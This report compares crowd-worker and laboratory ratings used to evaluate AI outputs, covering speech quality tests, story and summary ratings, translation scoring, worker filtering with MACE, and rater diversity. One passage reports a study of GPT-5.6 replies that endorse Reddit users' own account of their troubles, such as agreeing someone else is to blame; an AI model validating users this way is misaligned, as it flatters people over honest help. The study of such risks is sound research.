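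The choice of test may also have hidden differences between the groups. Iskender and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the groups' scores as if they came from unrelated summaries, although every group rated the same 50. If the summaries' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 in each group, and the two groups' scores correlated at 0.9, a simple test that ignores the pairing would need a difference of about 0.27 points to reach significance. A test that compares the two scores of each summary would need only about 0.09. The researchers had deliberately chosen summaries of very different quality, which made the unpaired comparison less sensitive.

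To show that two settings are interchangeable, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how large a difference would still be harmless, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 0.2 points in either direction, an observed difference of 0.05 with an interval from −0.25 to 0.35 is not significant, but the true difference could still exceed the limit. The same difference with an interval from −0.05 to 0.15 would support equivalence. Neither Iskender and colleagues nor Jonell and colleagues report such a test.

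These findings are still some evidence against a large effect of the setting, which would probably have shown up, at least on these tasks and with these carefully chosen crowds. But both studies date from before chatbots became common, when crowd workers could not easily use one to do a written task.

### Speech tests: high correlations, different scores

Telecommunications engineers have standard procedures for both settings. In the usual laboratory test, P.800, people listen to short recordings under controlled conditions and score them from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). P.808, a 2018 standard, adapts the test for crowds and adds checks on workers' hearing, equipment, surroundings and attention. The recordings in the comparisons below are mostly human speech that engineers damaged on purpose, but researchers use the same methods to judge AI systems that clean up or compress speech.

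Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity*, repeated three laboratory tests online, each on a different platform. The tests covered 48, 50 and 72 conditions, each a particular way of degrading the speech. Each laboratory test had 24 to 32 participants.

Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms in Crowdsourcing*, adapted a laboratory test called P.835 for crowds. The test evaluates software that removes background noise. Such software often damages the voice too, so listeners score the voice, the background noise and the overall quality separately. Naderi and Cutler created 12 conditions with known amounts of noise and distortion, collected about 86 crowd ratings for each, and compared the averages with existing laboratory scores.

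| Test | Correlation | Typical gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, British English | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Overall quality, Swiss German | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Overall quality, American English | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Noise removal: voice | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Noise removal: background noise | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Noise removal: overall quality | 0.97 | 0.33 |

*Crowd averages compared with laboratory averages on five-point scales. The first three rows are from Naderi and colleagues and use rank correlations. The last three are from Naderi and Cutler and use ordinary (Pearson) correlations. The typical gap is the root mean square error, which gives large gaps extra weight.*

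The crowd and laboratory scores are highly correlated, but the gaps between them are large for a scale that spans only four points. In the noise-removal test, the typical gap for the voice was 0.73 points. Comparing one system's crowd score with another's laboratory score could easily lead someone to pick the worse system.

The wide range of conditions also inflates the correlations, as it did with the German summaries. The 12 noise-removal conditions run from clean speech to speech with background noise as loud as the voice, so even listeners with poor headphones could put most of them in the right order.

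Video tests have produced similar correlations. *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024) checks a crowd method against laboratory ratings of video quality and reports correlations of 0.95 for individual clips and 0.96 for conditions. For one of the video collections, only 71% of the crowd's submissions passed the quality checks, so the match depended on discarding much of the data.

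A more recent comparison includes AI systems. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025) tested four codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission and then reconstruct it. Two used AI and two traditional signal processing. In a MUSHRA test, listeners hear several versions of a clip alongside the original and score each version from 0 to 100. Experts at the researchers' company took the test in a quiet room with wired headphones, while crowds on Prolific and Mechanical Turk took it wherever they were.

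The experts, Prolific raters and Mechanical Turk raters all ranked the four codecs in the same order. For individual clips, the experts' scores correlated at 0.95 with Prolific's and at about 0.9 with Mechanical Turk's. Prolific's average scores were also close to the experts', while Mechanical Turk's differed more, particularly for codecs of medium quality, and clustered near the top of the scale.

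The two crowds therefore differed from each other, although neither was in a laboratory. On Prolific, Lechler and colleagues admitted only people whose first language was English and who reported no hearing difficulties, but they did not apply those filters on Mechanical Turk. Stable results required about 25 ratings per item on Mechanical Turk, compared with about 15 on Prolific. No single verdict covers all crowds, because the platform and the entry requirements can affect how closely their scores match a laboratory's. The comparison with the experts is also limited, because they differed from the crowds in both training and setting.

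### Why a ranking can survive when the scores change

Correlation doesn't show whether one group gives higher scores overall or uses a narrower part of the scale. In this invented example, the crowd does both.

| System | Laboratory score | Crowd score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 4.2 | −0.3 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.4 | +0.9 |

Both groups rank the systems in the order A, B, C, D, and the correlation between their scores is 1, but the typical gap between the scores is 0.54 points. Each crowd score equals 1.5 plus 0.6 times the laboratory score, so this formula can convert either set of scores exactly into the other.

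Something similar happened with the British English recordings. When Naderi and colleagues adjusted the crowd's scores with the best-fitting straight line, the typical gap between crowd and laboratory scores fell from 0.49 to 0.17 points. The crowd had mostly judged the recordings as the laboratory group did, but used the rating scale differently.

Such a shift has several likely causes. People judge a recording partly against what they are used to hearing, so raters with different experience may score the same sound differently. Background noise can also hide faults, which would raise the scores of bad recordings more than those of good ones. Experience with technical faults may have the opposite effect. *Subjective Quality Assessment of Compressed Tone-Mapped High Dynamic Range Videos* (2024) reports that a small group of university students rated bad videos lower and good videos higher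 than a crowd did, and attributes the difference partly to the students' familiarity with video distortions. The two sets of scores still correlated at 0.85.

For the other two sets of recordings, the straight-line adjustment barely reduced the gap. There the groups must have disagreed about particular conditions, or one of them had too few ratings for a precise average. The Swiss German recordings had the lowest correlation. Naderi and colleagues suggest this is because the laboratory listeners were in Switzerland, while about 90% of the crowd was from Germany.

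Irregular differences of this kind can change a ranking, especially when systems have similar scores. Suppose each system's crowd score typically differs from its laboratory score by 0.17 points, the figure left after the adjustment for British English, and the direction is unpredictable. If the errors for two systems are independent, the typical error in the difference between their scores is √2 × 0.17, or about 0.24 points. Two systems a full point apart will almost certainly keep their order, but two that are 0.1 points apart could easily swap.

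Competitions often produce differences that small. A 2021 contest for AI noise-removal systems used Naderi and Cutler's crowd method as its main measure. The winner scored 3.78 for overall quality, and the next six teams scored between 3.37 and 3.58. Each team received about 2,600 ratings, which gave the averages a narrow confidence interval of 0.04. But that interval covers only how much the average might vary with other raters from the same crowd. A laboratory might have ordered the six runners-up differently. Errors for similar systems may partly cancel, so the estimate of 0.24 could be too pessimistic here.

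A ranking is safest when a change of raters affects every system equally. Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, although they used only crowds. They cleaned recordings of Japanese people speaking English and passed them through three programs that take speech apart and rebuild it. Native speakers of English and native speakers of Japanese then rated the results from 1 to 5.

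| Version | English speakers: "natural" | Japanese speakers: "natural" | Japanese speakers: "natural as non-native speech" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned recording only | 2.75 | 3.33 | 3.10 |
| BigVGAN | 2.71 | 3.24 | 3.05 |
| EnCodec | 2.58 | 3.14 | 3.07 |
| WORLD | 2.44 | 2.93 | 2.97 |

*Average scores for Japanese-accented English, by native language of the raters and the question they answered, from Onda and colleagues.*

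When asked simply how natural the speech sounded, Japanese speakers rated all four versions about half a point higher than English speakers did. The difference was nearly the same for each version, so both groups ranked them in the same order. But comparing scores across the two groups would have been misleading, because the worst version got 2.93 from Japanese speakers and the best got only 2.75 from English speakers.

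The third column shows ratings from Japanese speakers who judged how natural the recordings sounded "as non-native speech". The gap between the best and worst versions shrank from 0.40 to 0.13 points, and two programs swapped places. The differences are so small that the order is close to meaningless. Whether a ranking transfers therefore depends on asking the same question as well as finding similar raters.

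The half-point shift was also specific to the accent. For the cleaned recordings of Americans, the two groups' averages were almost identical (4.28 and 4.23). English speakers therefore rated the American recordings 1.53 points higher than the Japanese-accented ones, while Japanese speakers rated them only 0.90 points higher. The choice of raters could determine whether a speech system with a strong foreign accent but a slightly clearer voice than its rival gets the higher rating.

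The safest way to compare a new system with an old one is to have the same people rate both. If the old system's outputs still exist, the researcher can include them in the new test and ignore the old score.

### Do laboratory raters agree more?

The correlations above compare averages rather than individual raters, so they don't show whether laboratory participants agreed with one another more than crowd workers did. Iskender and colleagues' study doesn't show this either, because it reports kappa only for the two experts.

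The same gap affects research on newer AI systems. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) compared a crowd's ratings with those of experts, using answers from language models that look up documents first. Average agreement in the crowd was only 0.19, and it rose to 0.41 after a correction for workers' estimated competence. Experts also did not agree well enough for a reliable vote, so low agreement on such answers is not unique to crowds.

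Jonell and colleagues measured agreement between raters (as an ICC) and the consistency of each rater's own answers, and found no significant differences between the groups. They based this on overlapping confidence intervals, which is a weak test. For example, if two independent groups had ICCs of 0.40 (interval 0.30 to 0.50) and 0.55 (interval 0.45 to 0.65), the intervals would overlap even though the difference was statistically significant. With 24 people per group, the study could have missed a modest laboratory advantage.

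The speech tests contain better evidence. Naderi and colleagues give the average width of the confidence intervals in each laboratory test and the number of ratings per condition. They also report that the crowd's intervals were about 0.3 points wide with 115 ratings, and nearly the same for all three sets of recordings. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, so we can estimate how wide the crowd's intervals would be with as many ratings as the laboratory had.

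| Recordings | Ratings per condition in the laboratory | Laboratory interval | Estimated crowd interval with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| British English | 192 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Swiss German | 96 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| American English | 128 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The crowd's ratings were slightly more scattered than the laboratory's in all three cases. The crowd would have needed about 10% to 35% more ratings to make its averages as precise, though this estimate is rough because it comes from rounded figures. It also applies only after the researchers had removed people who failed the checks, which eliminated about a third of the ratings for the American English recordings. Someone still had to collect the discarded ratings and either pay for them or find a fair way to refuse them.

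Naderi and Cutler also report that the crowd's intervals were narrower than the laboratory's for the voice and overall quality, but wider for background noise. They don't give the number of laboratory ratings, so we can't tell from the widths which raters were more consistent.

*Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (Haghiri, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019), a study of visual perception, found a larger difference. The researchers distorted a landscape photograph in 100 ways, then showed people three versions at a time and asked which of two was more similar to the third. Eight people answered thousands of these questions in a dark room, sitting one metre from the same screen, with the images shown at a calibrated size. Mechanical Turk workers answered the same kind of question in 60 online sessions. The images were not AI outputs, but the task resembles comparing two AI-generated pictures.

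There were no correct answers to check against, so the researchers measured predictability. An algorithm used some of a person's answers to arrange the images on a map, with similar images close together, and then used the map to predict the rest of that person's answers. If someone often clicks at random, the predictions will fail. The crowd's answers were about five percentage points less predictable than the laboratory's and varied more from person to person. For the least predictable people, the difference exceeded ten points. The researchers had already excluded seven of the 60 sessions because the workers got too many obvious questions wrong.

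Besides the room, the laboratory participants had the advantages of practising on 100 questions, with an assistant to instruct them, and spreading their work over several days. They were still far from consistent. Three of them answered the same 2,000 questions in three separate sessions, and their answers matched their own majority choice about 90% of the time. Because at least two of any three answers must match the majority, this means they gave the same answer all three times to only about 70% of the questions.

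Haghiri and colleagues also used one person's answers to predict another's. In both the laboratory and the crowd, these predictions were only slightly worse than those based on the person's own answers. People evidently saw the images in much the same way, so most of their disagreement was probably noise. The laboratory's advantage on this task therefore looks like a real reduction in noise, and is hard to explain by the shared tastes of a narrow group of students.

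Combining several people's answers improved the predictions by about five points in both settings, but the crowd stayed about five points behind the laboratory group. This gap could remain even if the combined answers were right, because the researchers were still predicting one worker's individual answers, and no map can predict careless ones. The maps from the two settings looked very similar, apart from rotation and scale, which the method cannot determine.

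The widest gap appeared with a crowd that faced few entry requirements. *Measuring the expertise of workers for crowdsourcing applications* (Dubois, Gros and colleagues, 2019) describes how the telecommunications company Orange repeated a laboratory test of music quality with two crowds. The first was open to any English-speaking worker, and most who joined were in Asia. The second was limited to the United States. Five of the clips had known amounts of added noise, and a careful listener should score them in the expected order. The researchers used these clips to give each person an "expertise" score and set a pass mark.

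In the laboratory, 31 of 32 people passed, compared with 51 of 129 (40%) in the first crowd and 50 of 80 (63%) in the second. Dubois and colleagues suggest that some workers didn't take the task seriously and that others had poor equipment or noisy surroundings. They also point out that the clips were Western music, which may have been less familiar to the workers in Asia.

The score measures accuracy, but people who all hear the correct order also agree with one another, so it is good evidence that the laboratory ratings were less noisy than those of an unfiltered crowd. It also helps explain why the studies found different results. Jonell and colleagues paid crowd workers well, required long experience, and found no difference between the crowd and the laboratory. The speech researchers removed the ratings of people who failed their checks, and a small difference remained. Orange let almost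 anyone join its first crowd, and most of that crowd fell short of a standard that nearly everyone in the laboratory met.

After Dubois and colleagues removed the people who failed and applied a second measure of expertise, the average scores from both crowds were very close to the laboratory's. This was partly inevitable for the five clips with known noise, because the researchers had kept only workers who rated those clips in roughly the expected order. The other seven clips are a fairer test, and the crowd and laboratory averages nearly matched on those too.

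## Where does noise in crowd ratings come from, and how much can be removed?

Crowd ratings are noisy when raters stop paying attention, hurry, misread the question, struggle with the language or lack knowledge that the task needs. A laboratory helps with most of these problems, and a well-run crowd study can do nearly as well by testing workers and discarding careless answers. But in either setting, tasks that need special knowledge, such as spotting mistranslations, require raters who already have it.

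| Source of noise | What a laboratory changes | What a crowd study can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | An experimenter is present | Insert attention checks |
| Haste | Pay is usually by the hour or session | Set a minimum time, pay more |
| Misread instructions | Raters can ask questions | Pilot the task, give examples, test understanding |
| Weak command of the language | Researchers can speak to each rater | Test the language online |
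| Missing knowledge | Nothing, unless the raters are experts | Hire experts online |

### English teachers and crowd workers

One experiment shows several of these problems at once. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested whether raters would score stories by people above stories by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. They took 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a story by a forum user, had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. GPT-2's grammar was good, but its stories often drifted away from the prompt, so a careful reader should have scored them lower than the human stories on everything except grammar.

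The Mechanical Turk workers had to be in an English-speaking country and have at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Three separate groups rated the human stories on different days, and a fourth group rated the GPT-2 stories. A fifth group saw the human and GPT-2 stories for a prompt together. For comparison, three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, the GPT-2 stories, without knowing that a machine had written the second set.

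| Raters | Stories by | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, day 1 | People | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Crowd, day 2 | People | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Crowd, day 3 | People | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Crowd | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd, both together | People | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd, both together | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
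| Teachers | People | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

*Average scores from Karpinska and colleagues.*

The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on every criterion except grammar, and rated them 1.28 points higher for relevance. When crowd workers saw only one kind of story, the result depended on which day's ratings of GPT-2's stories were used for comparison. The human stories scored 0.31 points higher for likability than GPT-2's did on day 2, but slightly lower than GPT-2's did on day 1.

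The stories and instructions were the same on all three days, but the workers were different because the researchers let nobody take part twice. If the 600 ratings behind each average were independent, chance would rarely move that average by more than about 0.12 points between two days, yet likability moved by 0.36. The ratings were far from independent, since a few very productive workers supplied more than half of them, so each day's averages could depend on who those few workers were. On day 2 the workers agreed no better than chance, with alphas between −0.04 and 0.02.

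When workers saw both stories together, the gap in relevance grew to 0.79 points, and the gaps in coherence and likability grew to almost half a point. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories become more generous, and that a human-written story reminds them what a good one looks like. Showing the stories together also cancels differences in strictness, because the same worker scores both. A pair cost $0.35 to rate, compared with $0.40 for two separate stories. But agreement between workers stayed low, so the method is more useful for comparing authors than for judging a single story.

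Higher agreement does not explain most of the teachers' advantage either. Their alphas for the human stories ranged from −0.01 to 0.25, about the same as the crowd's better results. They agreed much better only on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, at 0.54. Each teacher also rated 400 stories, while most crowd workers rated one or two. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to start using the scale consistently, so some of their apparent expertise may be experience with the task.

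Even the teachers were sometimes inconsistent. Two of them re-rated 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating. They then discussed the stories and reached a consensus on 80% of them. The remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness.

### Inattention and haste

Mechanical Turk recorded how long each task took, but workers could open several tasks at once and complete them one after another, which inflated the times. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between a worker's submissions. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had spent an average of 22 seconds, with a median of 13. That is too short to read a story of around 130 words and rate it on four qualities.

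At $0.20 per story, a worker who takes 13 seconds earns about $55 an hour, while one who takes 50 seconds earns about $14. Pay per task rewards carelessness as long as nobody rejects the work. The teachers could also have gained by hurrying, because they received a fixed sum, but even the fastest teacher took about four times as long as the hurried worker. Hourly pay removes the incentive to hurry and is easy to arrange in a laboratory.

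Excluding everyone whose median time was under 40 seconds removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. On day 2, the exclusion raised the human stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, so hasty raters had apparently lowered the scores of good stories.

Careless answers do more harm than ordinary random error, because they also shrink the differences between systems. Suppose two systems are truly one point apart and 42% of ratings are random clicks. The clicks have the same average for both systems, so the expected gap falls to 0.58 points. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of this smaller gap more precise but doesn't bring it back to one point. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about three times as many ratings, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the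 gap.

### Misread instructions and weak English

An attentive rater can still answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a review of language tasks on Mechanical Turk in which 28% had flawed, vague or insufficient instructions. It also cites a survey of 478 questions about text quality from published evaluations, 279 of which did not define the quality being rated. Crowd workers who are unsure what "coherence" covers have to guess, and an attention check will not detect a wrong guess.

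Better instructions can remove much of this noise without a laboratory. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students in political science, each classified the same 100 texts by whether they dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement (alpha) was only 0.27. They then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they classified the texts again, alpha was 0.64. Some of the gain may have come from their familiarity with the texts or from having written the new rules themselves.

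Detailed instructions take time to follow. Gehrmann and colleagues describe a procedure for finding factual errors that produced high agreement, but each 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. A worker paid $0.20 per text has no financial reason to spend that long on it.

Raters' language ability also affects noise. Karpinska and colleagues repeated their test of human-written stories with workers from countries where English is not the main language. Coherence ratings fell to 3.45, compared with 3.92 to 4.11 in the English-speaking groups, and agreement on all four criteria was close to zero. But filtering workers by country is a crude substitute for a language test, because it excludes fluent speakers who live elsewhere and some workers disguise their location with software. Iskender and colleagues tested their crowd's German directly.

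### Knowledge that the task needs

Researchers can cleanly test the effect of raters' missing knowledge in translation by asking crowd workers and professionals the same question. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) took translations of news articles from a 2020 competition and added human translations. Crowd workers and professional translators scored them from 0 to 6, where 6 is perfect in both meaning and grammar.

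| English to German | Crowd | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

*Selected average scores from Freitag and colleagues. "Best" and "worst" follow the professionals' ranking.*

The professionals' scores span 1.84 points and the crowd's only 0.46. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked both human translations highest. The crowd rated more than 1,400 passages for each German translation, so a shortage of ratings cannot explain the narrow range of its scores.

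Random clicking also explains the scores poorly, because clicks spread evenly from 0 to 6 would average 3, and the crowd gave almost everything about 5. Workers probably overlooked errors that the professionals noticed, although some may have clicked a high score out of habit. Scores for the paraphrase, which linguists made by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could, are further evidence that the workers lacked knowledge. The professionals scored it above every machine translation, but the crowd put it below the best one. This fits the view of Freitag and colleagues that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites a similar pattern in an earlier project on 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little.

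The paper's most dramatic finding needs more caution because it compares different people using different methods. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found and how serious it was. Their ranking of the systems had a low correlation with the competition's official human ranking for German and a negative one for English, and most automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the official raters did. The official raters for German were researchers and translators, and those for English compared each translation with a human one instead of the Chinese original. The two sets of scores from 0 to 6 are a fairer test of expertise.

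Lay raters can also miss risks in the replies of current chatbots. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. Raters judged whether a reply endorsed the writer's interpretation of events, for instance by agreeing that someone else was to blame. By majority vote, lay raters caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified, though they correctly cleared 86% of the replies without the behaviour. Since a majority vote removes many individual slips, the missed cases suggest that lay raters share a blind spot.

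Crowd workers are better at judging the surface features of a text than its content. Gehrmann and colleagues cite one study in which Mechanical Turk workers were better at judging the language of summaries than their content, and another in which workers relied more on a text's form than on its content.

Expert raters can be hired online. Karpinska and colleagues repeated their experiment with three certified teachers hired on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, who also rated the human stories higher on everything except grammar. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with the crowd, $187.50 with the original teachers (30% more than the crowd) and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers (82% more than the crowd).

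### How the remedies work

A careful crowd study usually combines several remedies, roughly in this order:

1. Filter by record. The platform admits only workers with enough approved tasks and a high approval rate. This achieves little on Mechanical Turk, where researchers rarely rejected work and an estimated 95% of workers had a rate of 98% or more. When Karpinska and colleagues raised the requirement to 99% and 10,000 tasks, 35% of the ratings still came from workers who were too fast.
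2. Train and test. Workers read definitions and examples, rate a few practice items and then take a test with known answers. Training lets them settle on a use of the scale before their ratings count.
3. Pay for careful work. The fee should cover the time that a careful rater needs. Good pay may partly explain why Jonell and colleagues found online raters as attentive as laboratory raters.
4. Check attention. This catches people who don't read, but an attentive worker with no relevant knowledge will pass every check.
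5. Set a minimum time and a maximum workload. The minimum should follow from the length of the text, and the maximum stops a few fast workers from supplying most of the ratings.
6. Remove outliers. A statistical program such as MACE assumes that each answer is either an honest judgement or a guess, and uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how often each worker guesses. Researchers can then give unreliable workers less weight or drop them.

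Testing workers beforehand avoids collecting ratings only to discard them, but a strict test may reject nearly everyone.

### Choosing 12 workers out of 200

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) used a two-stage test in *A Needle in a Haystack* to find workers who could evaluate summaries. Applicants on Mechanical Turk had to be in the United States and have more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

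In the first stage, applicants studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article, and explained the instructions in their own words. They then judged whether each of three summaries had these qualities, and the researchers compared these answers with their own. The last summary included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers. Only applicants who passed the check and made at most one mistake could continue.

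The second stage tested endurance. Workers spent about an hour scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the most important information.

| Step | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Entered the first stage | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Passed the first stage | 26 |
| Started the second stage | 19 |
| Finished the second stage | 12 |

All 12 then accepted the real task, and eight completed it. They compared 120 summaries with reference summaries and rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in each also appeared in the other. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 other workers who did the same task without taking the tests.

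By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of about 13 ratings from untested workers would be as reliable as one rating from a selected worker. The number needed may be higher, because when Zhang and colleagues took the median score from groups of five untested workers, alpha rose only to 0.19, while the formula predicts 0.30 for an average of five.

Cleaning the untested workers' data afterwards worked less well. Keeping only those who spent long enough reading and completed at least three of the 30 sets of summaries left 25 people, but alpha hardly changed. MACE raised alpha to 0.38 by discarding four fifths of the workers. Its strictest setting gave 0.75, higher than the selected group's alpha, but left 12 of the 30 sets with no ratings.

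Selecting the 12 workers cost $514, or about $43 each. Workers who failed bore much of the burden, since the first stage paid only $1, which the researchers list as $2 an hour.

High agreement among the selected workers did not show that they were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their median scores correlated at 0.03 with experts' scores, but the confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to fairly high. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.83 with the experts', with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. The workers had passed a test of correctness, but its questions differed from those in the real task. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a correctness check to the second stage.

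### Are recent crowds reliable?

*The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* reports the more favourable result. Its collection, CrowdRAG-25, includes 47,320 judgements from 420 Prolific workers, who compared pairs of answers to the same query, some written by people and some by GPT-4o. Five workers judged each of the 1,352 pairs on seven questions, such as which answer was easier to follow. Workers had to speak English as their first language and have an approval rate above 99%. The researchers paid about $13 an hour and rejected anyone who finished a set of 15 pairs in under ten minutes.

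Even with these precautions, the average alpha was only 0.19. It rose to 0.41 after the researchers removed roughly the quarter of workers whom MACE rated least reliable, and to 0.48 after they also excluded the fifth of pairs that were hardest to tell apart. Scoring single answers on a four-point scale gave an alpha of only 0.21 after the same correction for unreliable workers. Comparing two answers therefore seems better, though the researchers tested single scores on just 47 answers.

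The researchers conclude that crowd comparisons are reliable if one controls for workers' competence. That is reasonable for the combined vote of three to five workers, for which the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.7 to 0.8. But this calculation overstates the crowd's reliability, because MACE scores workers by their agreement with others, and the researchers identified the hardest pairs by the lack of a majority. Removing low-scoring workers or the hardest pairs therefore raises agreement almost automatically.

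The results from *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) look much less favourable at first. The benchmark tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by correcting misinformation or leaving important decisions to the user. In a study with attention checks, 468 Prolific workers judged 900 replies, with about five judgements per reply. Agreement (alpha) between one worker's score and the average of the others was 0.32, compared with 0.58 between the AI judge, OpenAI's o3, and the human average.

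The 0.32 compares each worker with an average, so agreement between two single workers would be lower. Under the simple model behind the Spearman–Brown formula, it would be roughly 0.2, almost the same as in CrowdRAG-25 before any filtering. The two studies' findings on raw crowd ratings therefore differ less than their conclusions imply.

Sturgeon and colleagues suspect that the workers lacked knowledge or spent too little time. When the researchers inspected disagreements between the workers and the AI judge, they tended to side with the judge. This is weak evidence against the workers, because the judge was applying scoring rules the researchers had written.

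Nakamura and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage for crowd workers. They replicated classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and 165 American crowd workers. They compared the results with their own classifications, which they made separately and without special training for each task. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. Crowd workers consistently agreed with the researchers less than the models did, even though the study blocked copying and pasting and checked for bots.

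The researchers had used GPT-5.5 to help draft the instructions, which gave the models an advantage in the comparison. The task was to classify political documents, so the result may not carry over to ratings of quality. But the crowd, the models and the researchers all disagreed more on the same difficult texts, which suggests that some of the crowd's disagreement came from unclear cases rather than carelessness.

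### When filtering removes honest dissent

Suppose 60 of 100 careful raters prefer short answers and 40 prefer detailed ones. If a researcher drops everyone who often disagrees with the majority as "unreliable workers", the remaining 60 agree perfectly, and the researcher wrongly reports that everyone prefers short answers.

MACE cannot reliably distinguish a careless worker from a careful one with unusual tastes, because it uses only their answers. This matters less when a question has a correct answer. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), for example, used MACE scores to raise agreement among crowd workers making common-sense judgements about how long events last. For questions of taste, Gehrmann and colleagues advise against excluding raters for low agreement unless the researcher knows that the disagreement isn't subjective. Experts can hold conflicting views too, and *Why Expert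 Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats their disagreement as something to study rather than remove.

A filter based on agreement can also keep the wrong people. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), five language models and three people sorted messages into categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of pairs of models overlapped by 0.37 to 0.68 and those of pairs of people by about 0.52, but the overlap between models and people was only 0.30. If many workers in a crowd secretly used chatbots, their answers could form the majority, and the filter would discard the people who did the work themselves.

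It is safer to exclude people for signs of carelessness that don't depend on their opinions, such as impossible reading times or failed attention checks. These filters still change who remains, since a time limit may also remove fast readers, but they don't directly exclude anyone for holding a minority view. Researchers can report the results with and without the excluded ratings to show whether the filter changed which system won.

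## Is a crowd more diverse than a laboratory group, and does that reduce bias?

A crowd can be far more diverse than a laboratory group, but usually only if researchers recruit it that way. In some studies, the crowd had fewer nationalities, or fewer people, than the laboratory group. Even a diverse crowd reduces bias only if its mix of people resembles that of the system's users.

A laboratory recruits most of its raters from one town, often from its university, so local tastes can distort the ratings. If students there like dry humour, a chatbot that makes dry jokes will score too high. In a crowd from many places, opposite tastes partly cancel out in the average rating.

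Naderi and colleagues argue that in speech tests, people who listen at home on their own equipment may represent telephone customers better than a small group in a quiet room. But they knew of no reliable reports on how much the people, devices and surroundings vary in a standard crowd study.

### Who actually took part

The gesture study by Jonell and colleagues describes its three groups in unusual detail.

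| | Laboratory | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Nationalities | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Average age (standard deviation) | 28 (6) | 28 (6) | 41 (13) |
| Degree | 96% | 96% | 58% |
| Currently students | 66% | 46% | 0% |

The laboratory group had the most nationalities, although everyone in it lived in Stockholm and had answered a Facebook post. The Mechanical Turk group varied more in age and education, but it had only three nationalities because the study admitted only workers in the United States. Which group is more diverse depends on the task, since nationality may matter more for rating gestures and age for rating a chatbot's advice about pensions.

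The researchers matched the Prolific raters to the laboratory group, so their figures are little guide to how diverse the platform's raters normally are. Matching made the comparison of settings fairer but removed the diversity that is supposed to be the crowd's advantage.

Crowds are not always larger either.

| Task | People in the laboratory | People in the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures | 24 | 24 |
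| German summaries | 71 | 46 |
| Speech, British English | 32 | 68 |
| Speech, Swiss German | 24 | 64 |
| Speech, American English | 32 | 144 |

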